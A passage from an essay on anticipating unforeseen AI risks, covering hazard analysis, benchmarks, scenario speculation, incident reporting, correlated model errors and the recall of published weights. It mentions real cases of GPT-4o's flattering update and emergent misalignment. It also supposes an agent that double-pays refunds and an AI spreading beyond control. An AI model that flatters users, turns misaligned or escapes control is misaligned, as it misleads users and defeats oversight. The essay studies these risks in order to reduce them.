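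- failed to give it when it was needed
- gave it when it was not needed
- gave it too early, too late or in the wrong order
- stopped too soon or went on too long

If an AI agent that handles refunds for an online shop can take 20 different actions, the analyst has 80 questions to work through, four for each action. In answering one of them, the analyst might discover that the agent pays twice whenever the bank is slow to confirm a payment, even if nobody had listed double refunds as a risk.

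The number of questions grows quickly when agents interact. Two such agents have 20 × 20 = 400 pairs of actions, and each pair can go wrong in 4 × 4 = 16 ways, which makes 6,400 combinations. More fundamentally, the analyst needs a diagram of the system. Engineers can draw one of the agent's tools and permissions, but not of the model's reasoning. Touzet and colleagues explain that developers make a model by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, not by assembling parts they understand, so nobody has a blueprint of the result. A diagram of GPT-4o's training could have included "learns from examples of code" without giving an analyst any reason to think those examples would affect what the model said about Hitler.

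Because data on new AI harms are scarce, Touzet and colleagues also recommend asking experts for estimates and running Monte Carlo simulations, in which a computer repeats a calculation thousands of times with values drawn from the experts' ranges. This is a good way to see how uncertainties about each step combine, but it does not make up for missing data, because every run relies on the same guesses and no run can produce an outcome the analyst left out.

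The alternative is to experiment on the model itself without deciding in advance what to look for. Few published tests do this. Yu and colleagues sorted 210 AI safety benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) using Rumsfeld's categories, and counted 170 that test for known problems in known ways and only 2 that look for unknown unknowns. In one of the two, researchers had language models write large numbers of new test questions and found that some behaviours got worse as models got larger. In the other, researchers had several models play games together and observed herding.

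The count exaggerates the neglect, because benchmarks must stay fixed to allow comparison, which makes them poorly suited to exploration. Red teams do more open-ended work than benchmarks can show. Still, only 72 of the 210 benchmarks listed the risks they did not cover, and designers could easily be more candid about this.

Open-ended testing also requires somebody to recognise that an odd result matters. GPT-4o's expert testers noticed that something was off, but they had only an impression, and the model's test scores were good. A company could require its staff to investigate such impressions before a release, as Jensen investigated the extra peaks that appeared beside DDT in his measurements. This would delay releases, and the investigations would often find no problem.

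### Dark speculation

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that no one has imagined. It proposes a process for moving as many as possible from the third group to the second. One team writes a detailed story of a catastrophe involving AI. A separate group of insurance underwriters then estimates how likely it is and how much damage it would do. An agency publishes the story and the estimates, and the process starts again.

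The idea comes from terrorism insurance. The US Treasury sends insurers a description of a hypothetical attack, including its date, street corner and wind direction, and asks what it would cost them.

The mathematics is simple in its basic form. Write λ for the expected number of such disasters a year, ξ for the average loss from one and π for the chance that an ordinary analyst would have considered the scenario anyway. Someone who does not speculate then underestimates the expected yearly loss by:

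(1 − π) × λ × ξ

If a hazard has a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing a $10 billion loss, and the analyst had a 30 per cent chance of thinking of it, the analyst's estimate of expected annual losses will be too low by an average of 0.7 × 0.01 × $10 billion, or $70 million.

Keeping the writers and the underwriters apart is sensible because a writer has every reason to make a story frightening, while an underwriter who did not write it can more easily judge it almost impossible. Carpenter and colleagues argue that the method could therefore calm excessive fears as well as correct complacency. A good story might also reveal a point at which someone could prevent the disaster, which would be valuable even if the probability assigned to the story were useless.

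The probabilities may well be useless. The formula gives the right correction only if the underwriters' figures are right, and Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check those figures against an event that has not happened. The Treasury's exercise asks insurers mainly for losses, so it is a precedent for only half of the method. A detailed story makes losses easy to estimate, but it also makes probabilities hard to interpret. If a story has five independent details, each with a 1 in 10 chance of being right, the exact story has a probability of 1 in 100,000. The useful number is the combined probability of all similar stories, and somebody has to decide which stories count as similar.

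Carpenter and colleagues list other limits. Writers tend to imagine disasters like the ones they know, and malicious people might learn from the published stories. The estimate omits any disaster that nobody imagines, and an analyst who has worked through a hundred scenarios may wrongly conclude that little has been missed. New AI abilities may create new dangers faster than the writers can describe them.

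The history of ozone also suggests that speculation is difficult when the relevant facts are unknown. In 1934, a team of writers could have linked Chapman's idea of a hole in the ozone layer to refrigerators only by a wild guess, because nobody yet knew where refrigerant gases went. Speculation works best when the facts exist but are scattered among specialists, as they were for MTBE, so it should help more with institutional ignorance than with societal ignorance.

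### Learning from incidents

Since no list of risks will be complete, it is important that people hear quickly about harm that has begun. Under the EU's Code of Practice, companies must send a first report of a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on what happened. California allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

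Both systems mainly cover serious harm of kinds that legislators could describe. The British test caused no harm, and the flattering version of GPT-4o had no obvious victim in its first days, so a company could reasonably have decided that neither was a serious incident. Yet other developers could learn from reports of such events with the least harm. American pilots have been able to report near misses confidentially to NASA since 1976, and regulators normally waive penalties for honest mistakes that pilots report. A similar scheme for AI could accept reports of any behaviour that surprised the people running a model, without asking them to name a harm.

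A good collection of incident reports might support a Good–Turing estimate of how often new types of incident appear, but the estimate would soon be out of date because developers replace their models every few months. The public AI Incident Database also relies largely on news reports, so it contains few of the slow or private harms that journalists are unlikely to notice.

### Dependence on a few models

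Many products run on models from the same few developers, so a flaw in one update can reach hundreds of millions of people within days. Using models from several companies would limit the damage only to the extent that the models fail differently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim and colleagues, examined more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, far more often than if they had guessed independently. Betley and colleagues also found emergent misalignment in an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, though it was weaker than in GPT-4o. A hospital that used both models as a precaution would have had less protection than it expected.

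A greater diversity of developers would not always make people safer. If an AI system could spread or act beyond anyone's control, like an invasive species, every additional developer would be another chance for that to happen.

### Weights that nobody can recall

OpenAI could withdraw its flattering update within days because the model ran on computers the company controlled. Once a developer has published a model's weights, a correction reaches only the users who install it, so a flaw can persist much as a long-lasting chemical does. Suppose a hidden flaw is doing $10 million of harm a month when somebody discovers it. A company that can shut the model down within a week limits the further harm to about $2 million. If people keep using copies and that use halves every year, the further harm totals about $170 million. If the chance of such a flaw is 3 per cent, the ability to withdraw the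 model is worth about $5 million to society.

Published weights also have large benefits, which could easily exceed that figure. They let outside researchers look for problems the developer missed, and Betley and colleagues used them to show that emergent misalignment was not limited to OpenAI's models. They also make users less dependent on a single supplier. The calculation is therefore more often a reason to delay the release of weights than to forbid it. A developer could offer a new model through its own servers for several months, collect reports of surprises and then publish the weights. Researchers stagger the first doses in drug trials for the same reason. But the delay would reveal only harms that appear within those months with the developer's safeguards in place. People who have the weights can retrain the model and remove the safeguards, and some of what they might do with it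 would still be untested.
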